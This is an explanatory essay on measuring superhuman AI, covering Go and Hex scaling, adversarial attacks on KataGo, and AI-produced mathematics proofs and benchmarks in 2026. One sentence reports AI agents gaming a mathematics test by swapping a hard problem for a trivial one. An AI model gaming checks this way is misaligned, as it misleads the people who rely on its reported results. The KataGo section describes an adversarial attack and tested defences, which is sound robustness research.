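In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory. The game allows far more moves per turn than chess, and it is hard to tell from a position who is winning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind's program AlphaGo handled both difficulties with two kinds of neural network. A policy network proposes promising moves, and a value network estimates who will win. A tree search uses both to look ahead, mostly exploring the moves that seem best so far.

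The World Economic Forum (2017) reports that AlphaGo first learned to imitate expert players by studying 30 million of their moves, then improved by playing itself, which took several months of computer time. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1. A later version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017.

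DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., October 2017), learned without any human games. It started with the rules and random moves. Its training works because a search usually finds better moves than the network proposes by itself, so the network can learn from the moves the search finds.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The search follows A a few turns ahead, finds that it loses a group of stones, and spends 70% of its effort on B and only 15% on A. Those shares become the network's new targets. The quantity that training reduces is, leaving out a small technical term,

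(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

Here v is the network's prediction of the result and z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each move a, p(a) is the probability the network gave it and π(a) is the share of the search spent on it. After training, the network proposes B sooner, so the next search starts from better suggestions and can look further along the good lines. The targets improve as the player does, and no term in the formula refers to human play.

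After three days and about five million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. After 40 days it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated Ke Jie, equivalent to a lead of about 363 Elo points. Three days is a little misleading as a measure of experience, since a person playing one game a day would need more than 13,000 years to play five million. The matches show that a program could pass the best players without training on human games, but they don't isolate the effect of leaving those games out, because AlphaGo Zero also had a simpler and better design.

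AlphaZero applied the same method to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, again starting from the rules. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, and that the fully trained program won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. AI Impacts reads AlphaZero's chess rating from a small, poorly labelled chart as just under 3500, about 600 points above Carlsen's best.

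### Strength and computation in Hex

AlphaZero's results come from a few very large training runs. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) instead trained about 200 small AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Hex has simple rules and works on a board of any size. On boards up to 9×9, a program called MoHex can play perfectly, so Jones could measure how far each network fell short of perfect play.

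Strength followed the same course at each board size. With very little training compute, the networks played no better than random. Beyond a certain amount, the best networks gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, then levelled off at perfect play.

Larger boards shifted this curve without changing its slope. Each extra row and column made the gap between random and perfect play about 500 points wider, multiplied the compute needed for any improvement by four, and multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Perfect play on a 9×9 board therefore takes about 7^6, or nearly 120,000, times as much compute as on a 3×3 board. Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones well.

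A gain of 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute means that a network with twice its opponent's compute should win about 70% of games. Jones rounds this to two-thirds and notes that a simple lottery gives the same figure if each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. Training in Hex may therefore amount to collecting strategies and using the best one, though Jones says the figures may agree only by coincidence.

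Networks could also make up for less training by searching more during play. With ten times the training compute, a network needed only about one-fifteenth of the compute during play to reach the same strength, until the search was down to a single position. Jones had expected that gaining strength through extra search would take much less compute than it did, but he points out that search improves only the move at hand, while training improves play in every position.

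In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. None of these curves has a step or a pause that would suggest a human barrier. Jones didn't mark human players on his Hex charts, so they can't show exactly where the networks passed people, but any pause near that point would have appeared as a bend in the curve.

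### Beating superhuman Go programs

A rating summarises results against typical opponents, but an opponent who looks for weaknesses may do much better. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. This adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

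The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked when KataGo played without search, and a rule against early passing stopped it. The second adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

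KataGo is much stronger than any person in normal play when it searches 4,096 positions per move, but the ring attack won 97% of games against it at that setting. The attack still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The adversary loses to amateurs at ordinary Go.

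These results form a loop in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Elo ratings can't describe this loop because they rank all players on a single scale of strength. Grace made a similar assumption when she dated the crossing in Go. She inferred from AlphaGo Zero's 89 wins over the May version that it would also have beaten Ke Jie more than half the time, which is probably right but not guaranteed.

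People can use the ring attack too. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a professional practically certain to beat anyone. KataGo was superhuman only against opponents who didn't know about the attack.

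KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. The existing adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

| Defence | Result against a newly trained adversary |
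|---|---|
| Much more practice on ring positions | lost 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | lost 81% at 512 positions, 4% at 4,096 |
| A different type of neural network | lost 78% at 65,536 positions |

The second defence did best because the new adversary almost stopped winning once the defender searched more. But the attacker from the ninth round still won 42% of games when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack took fairly little compute, and that all three defences increased the compute needed for new attacks but didn't prevent them. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which people can easily learn to avoid.

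They suspect that self-play is partly responsible. A program that practises only against itself meets only the positions it tends to create, and both players misjudge those positions in the same way. Self-play with an exactly determined winner can therefore take a program far past the best person in normal games and still leave it with mistakes that a beginner can be taught to avoid.

### From games to other kinds of thinking

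Games suit this kind of training unusually well because their rules are exact and determine who won, and a computer can simulate them quickly. Jones could run 700 million test games, at about a thousand a second on each graphics chip, but nobody can run a company or a drug trial that many times to see which decisions work. The rules of Go also identify the winner as reliably between two superhuman players as between two beginners, so the training signal doesn't get worse as the players improve.

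The claim that nothing special happens at the human level is therefore well supported for games, but it doesn't automatically apply to other work. In diagnosing eye disease, programs were graded against the combined opinion of several experts, so a program could beat each doctor but couldn't score above the group. Work outside games needs its own source of reliable feedback, such as a program that checks proofs.

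The game histories are sometimes also used to argue about how quickly machines will pass through the human range. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds, which suggests that a machine would cover it almost at once. AI Impacts replies that machines took decades to cross the human range in most of the games it examined. It also notes that people differ enormously in ability at some tasks. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100.

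The decades of slow progress in chess are a fair objection to the idea that the human range is always narrow, but they don't imply that other abilities will take decades too. The time depends on how much ability each doubling of resources adds and how fast the resources grow. About 2,100 Elo points separate a chess beginner from the best human rating. The table shows how many doublings would cover that range at three different rates of Elo gain per doubling.

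| Resource | Points per doubling | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for chess programs | 30 to 60 | 35 to 70 |
| Training compute in Hex | 150 | 14 |
| Human brain size | 300 | 7 |

The last row is Grace's very rough estimate, which extrapolates the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence far beyond the brains anyone has measured. She uses it to suggest that an AI based on how people think might cross the range faster than chess programs did. Resources are also growing faster now. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, 14 doublings take about four years. This is only an illustration, because other kinds of work may not have a chess-sized gap, and nobody has measured how many points each doubling adds there.

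A list of completed crossings also leaves out the tasks on which machines stalled. On object handling, AI Impacts cited the roboticist Aaron Dollar's estimate that 20 years of work had covered less than 1% of the distance to human grasping. Robots still struggled to grip laundry and dishes in late 2026, so the table has no end date for this crossing.

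## Comparisons with experts and with problems no human has solved

Few kinds of work outside games have rules that determine who did better, and an answer key written by people can't be used to identify answers better than the ones it contains. Researchers have found several other ways to recognise superhuman work, but each misses certain errors.

### Marking answers without an answer key

Judges can score a prediction once the outcome is known, so they don't need to be as skilled as the forecaster. For example, they can compare a person's election odds with the vote, or a program's predictions with the next day's weather or a laboratory's later measurement of a protein's shape.

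Luck makes this method slow. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose each event in a series has an 80% chance of happening. One forecaster says 80% every time and another says 70%.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average |
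|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The worse forecaster gets the better score on one question in five. About 250 unrelated questions are needed for the expected gap between the two forecasters' average scores to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Real questions are often related, since one surprising election can decide several of them. Checking forecasts against outcomes reliably reveals large errors, but it can miss a small, real lead over the best human forecasters.

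Contradictions reveal some errors without waiting. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for pairs of answers that couldn't both be right. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of two equivalent boards. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get worse, which a record can't do. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a serious crime to his record. A failed check proves that something is wrong even if nobody knows the right answer. Passing proves much less, because a forecaster can be consistent and still predict the wrong winner of every match.

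In mathematics, a program can check a whole proof. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its core program, the kernel, verifies every step, however long or difficult the proof is. But the kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the claim as written in Lean. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out, people still have to check that this claim matches the famous problem and not an easier one that resembles it.

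Experts can also judge a machine's work directly or compare it with a rival's. Someone who can't solve a problem may still recognise a good solution. In the second round of First Proof, the organisers gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but never published. Thirty referees reviewed the 39 submitted proofs, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Referees can assess originality and clarity, which Lean does not check, but they may disagree, and they can miss errors in arguments they don't fully understand. A win in a head-to-head contest shows only that the machine beat the people who took part. KataGo, for example, beat professionals at Go despite having a flaw that amateurs could learn to exploit.

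All of First Proof's problems had human solutions, so even a perfect score would only have matched the contributors. A correct answer to a problem that nobody has solved goes further, but a problem listed as open may have a solution that people have overlooked. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts the reply from Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems. "Open" on his site meant that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed.

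### Sixty-eight conjectures chosen in advance

By the summer of 2026, AI systems had solved some problems that no human had solved. The mathematician Terence Tao objected that these cases didn't amount to a scientific study. Companies announced successes but not failures, and rarely disclosed the cost or how much people had guided the model. It was often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. In an earlier database of attempts at Erdős problems, described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, the success rate was 1% to 2%, and most of the successes were on easier problems.

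Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, responded with a fixed list of problems. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed most difficult and interesting from the 652 Erdős problems then open on his site. A human solution to any of them had to merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access, but it could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A separate program then checked the proof from scratch and rejected it if the model had altered the statement, redefined one of its terms or added an assumption. These checks block the kind of trick that AI agents used at the simulated mathematics conference, where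 they replaced a hard problem with a trivial one.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI, which ran the benchmark, made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. These show that its lead wasn't luck, though a lead of only two problems easily could have been. The table covers all of Astra's attempts at the problems it solved.

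| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126, which mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, every time. It failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other problems, which made up most of the list. Its ability was therefore uneven even within a single subject.

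An example is Problem 1. Erdős asked in 1931, when he was 18, how small the largest number in a set of whole numbers can be if no two different selections from the set have the same sum. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both have this property, but the second has a smaller largest number. In a set of n numbers, doubling each time, as in the first set, makes the largest number 50% of 2ⁿ, and the best known constructions had reduced this to about 22%. Erdős conjectured that the percentage could never go below some fixed level above zero. Astra disproved this by showing that the percentage can be as small as you like if the set is large enough.

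The answer to Problem 74 was also unexpected. The problem concerns colouring the points of a network so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Suppose two colours are enough for any finite part of the network once a few lines are removed. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of removed lines grew with the size of the part. Astra proved that if this number grows slowly enough, three colours are always enough. The proof is elementary, which suggests that people may have missed it partly because they expected the opposite answer.

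The scores probably understate what the models can do in mathematics, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in an 18-page argument. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, largely because the argument relied on a deep theorem that nobody had formalised.

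Mathematicians solve open problems too, so solving one doesn't by itself make a machine superhuman. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) has no group of people working on its 68 problems under the same conditions as the machines. But most of the problems had received a great deal of attention over decades, so people's past attempts provide a rough comparison. By 29 October 2026, the benchmark listed 17 of the problems as solved by someone, with or without AI. OpenAI alone had solved many of them in a single release.

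### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. If each family answers about one problem, OpenAI published results on about 9% of the problems. Knowing the total partly answers Tao's objection about undisclosed failures. But OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland demanding that it also identify the problems the model failed to solve.

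About 42% of the manuscripts' main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because a sign error in one invalidated a central argument, and the other two depended on it, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). It also revised 14 others. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, thought only seven were relevant, and found only one formally verified.

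Even if every result without a Lean proof failed, well over a hundred would probably remain. Perhaps no individual mathematician has settled so many open problems across so many fields. The problems vary in importance, but they include the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a large class of optimisation problems, no efficient method can do slightly better than a standard approximation. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof of this conjecture has a Lean certificate. He also observed, the day after the release, that people had understood almost none of the new proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the conjecture and found much of the manuscript unclear.

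A certificate may not verify the argument in the paper. In September OpenAI published a solution, with a Lean proof, to a version of the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof didn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. So Lean may never have checked the argument that readers of the paper study to learn why the theorem is true.

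### Proofs that nobody understands yet

The strongest case came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the library's version of the hypothesis, and separate checkers then verified the proof, which runs to about 17 million lines.

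These checks address the main risk in Lean, that someone has proved the wrong statement. Anthropic announced the result in the week of its stock-market listing, but the checks make its interest in the result largely irrelevant to whether the theorem is true. However, Alpöge published no human-readable version, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody fully understood the proof.

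Five physicists were in a similar position with the Yang-Mills problem, which concerns the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved the first half of the problem, that the theory is mathematically sound. The physicists checked that the Lean statement matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. They published the Lean version but not the written one.

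Mathematicians use proofs to learn methods and find connections between fields, so a proof without an explanation is less useful to them than to a company that wants to show what its model can do. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. The result had simplified his work, but he wasn't sure anyone understood the proof, which nobody had yet verified. The lack of understanding matters less for measuring ability, because a machine can check whether an answer is right even if nobody can explain it.

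### Speed, breadth and reaching further

A machine can beat experts by working faster and more cheaply, by knowing more, or by finding something that no expert could have found with the same knowledge and more time. Only the last would show reasoning beyond the human range, and it is the hardest to establish.

There is strong evidence that AI can solve open problems quickly. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve its version of the Navier-Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. The company estimated that the text its model generated to solve ten other open problems, announced in August 2026, would cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices, a figure quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That is $200 per problem,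 but it appears to leave out attempts at problems the model didn't solve. When failed attempts are included, as in the Erdős benchmark, one solution costs about $10,000, based on $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate.

That is already cheap for a result worth publishing in a good journal, and the price should fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, attempts that cost $10,000 now would cost about $160 in three years, even if the models got no better at mathematics.

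Much of AI's early success on these problems came from its breadth of knowledge. According to Scientific American, AI tools helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved in the months after October 2025, mostly by searching the literature. No person can read hundreds of thousands of papers, so this search ability is superhuman, but people had produced the solutions it found. A model that combines two known techniques from distant fields is harder to classify, because the result is new but an expert who knew both fields might have found it.

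Persistence may matter as much as breadth. The Yang-Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme was very complicated but had no obvious obstacles. He thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the machine did work that people could have done but didn't. Witten guesses that a solution to the second half of the problem, for which no comparable groundwork exists, is still far off.

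The Riemann proof and the answer to Erdős's first problem are the best candidates for going beyond human ability, because so many able people had worked on these problems for so long, but neither is conclusive. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built. So does any modern proof, including those by the best mathematicians, so this doesn't count against the machine's ability. It does leave open whether machines can create such structures themselves, which the abstraction barrier would prevent.

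### Disputes over credit

How much a result shows about a machine also depends on what people contributed to it. By Alpöge's account, as Hindustan Times relays it, he contributed substantially to the Riemann proof. He started from a result Sergei Stepanov proved in 1969, which resembles the Riemann hypothesis but belongs to an easier area. Stepanov used a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how many were needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he isn't yet an expert in those parts of the argument.

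On this account, a mathematician working with Claude did what mathematicians working alone had not. The certificate doesn't show whether Claude could have found the approach without him, because Lean checks a proof without recording who had which idea. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis, has a similar problem. Its president said that the institute wrote its rules before AI could do such work, and it hasn't decided whether to award Alpöge the prize.

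The Navier-Stokes result led to a more bitter dispute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem themselves, and posted their own papers on fluid equations the day OpenAI announced its solution. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that they accused the company of accessing their data, using their ideas and then spending about $15 million on computing power to find a solution. OpenAI denied this. Nobody disputes that its system produced a proof, but if the central ideas came from people, the proof is much weaker evidence that a machine can find such ideas. A proof that cost $15 million would also be weak evidence of what a model can do in an ordinary attempt. Only a complete record of the prompts, the model's attempts and the material it could see would settle such questions, and companies have commercial reasons to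 keep that record private.

People can also reach a milestone at about the same time as an AI. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own major result because of rumours that an AI proof was coming. When human researchers are that close, an AI finishing first is clearer evidence that it is faster than that it has an ability people lack.

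### Finding tests that stay hard

Feedback becomes scarce once machines outperform the people who would judge them, and the shortage already affects mathematics. First Proof needed two or three referees for each submission, and at that rate OpenAI's manuscripts would need between 1,400 and 2,200 referee reports. Lean can check the logic in place of referees, but only for claims that someone can state exactly. Nobody can write a Lean proof that a company should enter a new market or that a philosophical argument is good. METR's staff could see that the evaluations that models designed for them were useless, but they would find it harder to grade designs better than their own.

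Open problems are an attractive test for systems above the human level, because researchers can keep adding harder ones. Bloom set no upper limit on difficulty when he chose his 68 problems. But once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training, so Adamczewski and Bloom propose removing solved problems and comparing models on the rest. By the end of October, that would have left 51. Astra scores zero on those, because all five problems it solved are among those removed. The shorter list can distinguish future models from each other, but it no longer shows how Astra differed from earlier models.

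Other benchmarks use problems whose answer is an object that a program can check, such as a curve with unusual properties. Like the factors of a very large number, these objects are hard to find but easy to check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes such a set, in which a solution counts towards the headline results only after a mathematician has confirmed it. Adamczewski and Bloom argue, however, that most open problems don't fit this format because they ask for a general proof. Some of the objects may also not exist. The set's makers estimate that 10% to 40% of its problems are unsolvable, so nobody knows the highest achievable score. In July 2026 they removed two problems because the checking programs couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* adds that anyone can buy access to these programs and that OpenAI is the only buyer so far. A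 company with access could use the programs to reward its model during training, which would make the model's score a poorer guide to its ability on other problems.

Consistency checks work in more subjects, including law and forecasting, and they have no answer key to leak. They are a weak measure of progress above the human level because they count a model's contradictions without measuring how good its answers are. A developer could also train a model to avoid contradictions without making it more accurate.

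None of these tests measures how well a machine chooses problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems, and that in much of mathematics the right question is harder to find than its answer. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model itself posed some of the questions it answered in October, because those questions were so specialised or ran against what experts believed. According to Infobae, the company didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the model did pose them, judging their quality would take years, because mathematicians usually recognise a good question by the work it leads to.

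## Theoretical arguments about the room above human level

Benchmarks and contests measure abilities that machines already have to some degree. They are little help in predicting abilities that machines lack entirely, because there is no trend to extrapolate, and they can't show how far above the best person a machine might get. Researchers have to approach those questions by reasoning from brains, evolution, mathematics and physics.

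### Why draughts came before walking

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult's level, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals' ability to see and move has evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People find reasoning hard because they are still bad at it, and the task itself may not be very difficult.

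A skill's evolutionary age can't fully explain why machines would struggle to match it. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, points out that basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil thinks the skill must also have mattered greatly for survival and reproduction, so that natural selection had both the time and the pressure to produce an excellent method for it.

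He argues that evolution must have worked on the brain's method of learning, since the genome is too small to hold what the brain learns. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which at one byte each would fill 100 terabytes. The human genome holds less than one gigabyte. Genes can therefore specify the brain's layout, its way of learning and some instincts, but each person has to learn nearly everything else.

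Strong selection also leaves little variation between people. Nearly everyone can walk across a crowded room, but a few mathematicians are many times as productive as the average one, so mathematics seems harder. As a rough guide, Erdil suggests that if the best people far outperform the median person after equal training, evolution has probably optimised the skill very little, and machines should learn it early. In December 2024 he expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing and composing, and parts of senior management before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

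Two years later, mathematics and programming were well ahead of household robotics, as Erdil predicted, though the pattern was already starting to show when he wrote. The idea explains less about judgement, since METR found models much worse at designing good evaluations than at coding, even though designing evaluations is as new in evolutionary terms as proving theorems. Differences in data and feedback explain this better, and Erdil himself expected a shortage of data to hold AI back in management.

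The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan regards superhuman AI reasoning as a myth. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. He thinks it comes from the tasks researchers choose to discuss, because they ignore those that are easy for everyone, such as noughts and crosses, and those that are hard for everyone, such as predicting share prices. If equal numbers of tasks are easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people and easy only for machines, then difficulty for people has no correlation with difficulty for machines. If researchers leave out the first two groups, the correlation becomes −1.

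This is a good objection to the paradox as a law about all tasks, but a weaker one to Erdil's version, which concerns the order in which machines will learn jobs that people already do. Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, since reasoning about the real world may depend on the same common sense that machines find hard. He warns against relying on the paradox for reassurance about robots, because computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until progress suddenly sped up around 2012.

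### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain proves that a physical system can do everything people can do with a limited amount of matter and energy. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of answering the title's question. One estimates the operations needed to model the brain's cells and connections in enough detail to reproduce what they do. Another estimates the computation an artificial system needs to do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales that up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit.

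The method Carlsmith trusted most put the computing power needed to match the human brain at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a ten-thousandfold error, the full width of the first range, changes a forecast date by only four years.

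Carlsmith stresses that building a machine to match people takes memory, fast connections and the right software as well as enough computation, and that the software may be very hard to create. His estimate removes a lack of computation as one possible obstacle, because a single chip costing about $10,000 in 2020 could already perform around 10^14 FLOP per second.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses similar figures to judge tasks that machines can't yet do. He thinks extrapolation fails for such tasks. A table of AI's important abilities published in 2016, for example, listed neither programming nor mathematics nor answering questions. He prefers to start with what the brain needs, how much data exists and how expensive it is to get a reward signal. For any mental task people can do, he lists four conditions that would together be sufficient:

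| Resource | Sufficient amount, judging by the brain |
|---|---|
| Computation while running | 10^15 FLOP per second |
| Computation for training | 10^24 FLOP, from about a billion seconds of life before the age of 30 |
| Training data | what a person sees in a lifetime |
| Learning algorithm | well under 100 megabytes, found with far less than 10^45 FLOP of search |

Developers can already meet the first three conditions for most tasks. The remaining gap must therefore lie in the algorithm, and Erdil tries to estimate the chance of finding it. Developers had already used perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP on the search, and evolution could have used at most 10^45. He assumes that the total required is equally likely to fall at any power of ten in between. If the cumulative computation used rises a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover 3 of the 15 to 19 remaining powers of ten, which gives a chance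 of up to 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model. But he argues that the chance of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly higher than 10%, because developers can use extra computation to make up for a worse algorithm.

The figure depends almost entirely on assuming equal odds. Someone who thinks evolution searched very inefficiently would put most of the probability near the lower end and get a much higher chance. The list of conditions is more useful than the date because it shows what is missing.

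The brain also gives the simplest reason to expect room above the human level. A 2016 draft of Kaj Sotala's paper on superintelligence lists constraints on human intelligence that have little to do with how useful more intelligence would be. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, the brain uses a lot of energy, nerve signals are slow, and larger brains must use a growing share of their volume for wiring. Sotala sees no reason why extra intelligence should stop being useful at the exact point where these constraints stopped it from growing.

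Natural selection favors a larger brain only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, so human brains may have stopped growing partly because further gains were small. But that balance depended on how hard it was for our ancestors to find food and survive childbirth. A company with a power station faces different constraints, and may find it worth paying for improvements that were not worthwhile for our ancestors.

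### What experts have that novices lack

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) looks at research on human experts to judge what a machine could do with greater resources. This research suggests that expertise consists largely of good mental representations, which let someone recognise a situation, know what matters in it and expect what comes next. Novices deliberate over their options, while experts often see what to do at once.

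In one case described by the psychologist Gary Klein, a fire lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He at first credited extrasensory perception, but he had compared the scene with his memory of other fires and found that it didn't fit.

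Such recognition works only if the environment is regular enough to learn and gives clear feedback. Sotala cites a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which found that weather forecasters, chess masters, mathematicians and livestock judges develop real expertise, while clinical psychologists, parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts often don't, however long they have worked. An analyst may never find out whether a judgement was correct, and the next case may be too different for the answer to help.

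Narayanan suggests that missing feedback and missing knowledge limit both human and machine reasoning. Nobody can write millions of legal arguments and learn immediately which are good, and a medical AI can't draw on discoveries that nobody has made. He is probably right about the source of the limits, but people and machines can share these limits and still perform differently. For example, a parole officer sees a few hundred cases in a career, while a machine could study the outcomes of every case in a country's records.

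In a draft, Sotala describes several ways for a machine to learn more from the same feedback. It can learn from records as well as from live practice, as chess players do when they guess a grandmaster's next move and then look it up. A machine can do this with a vast number of games at once. Recorded conversations could also teach it to predict people's behaviour, though Sotala accepts that subjects such as physics would probably need new experiments.

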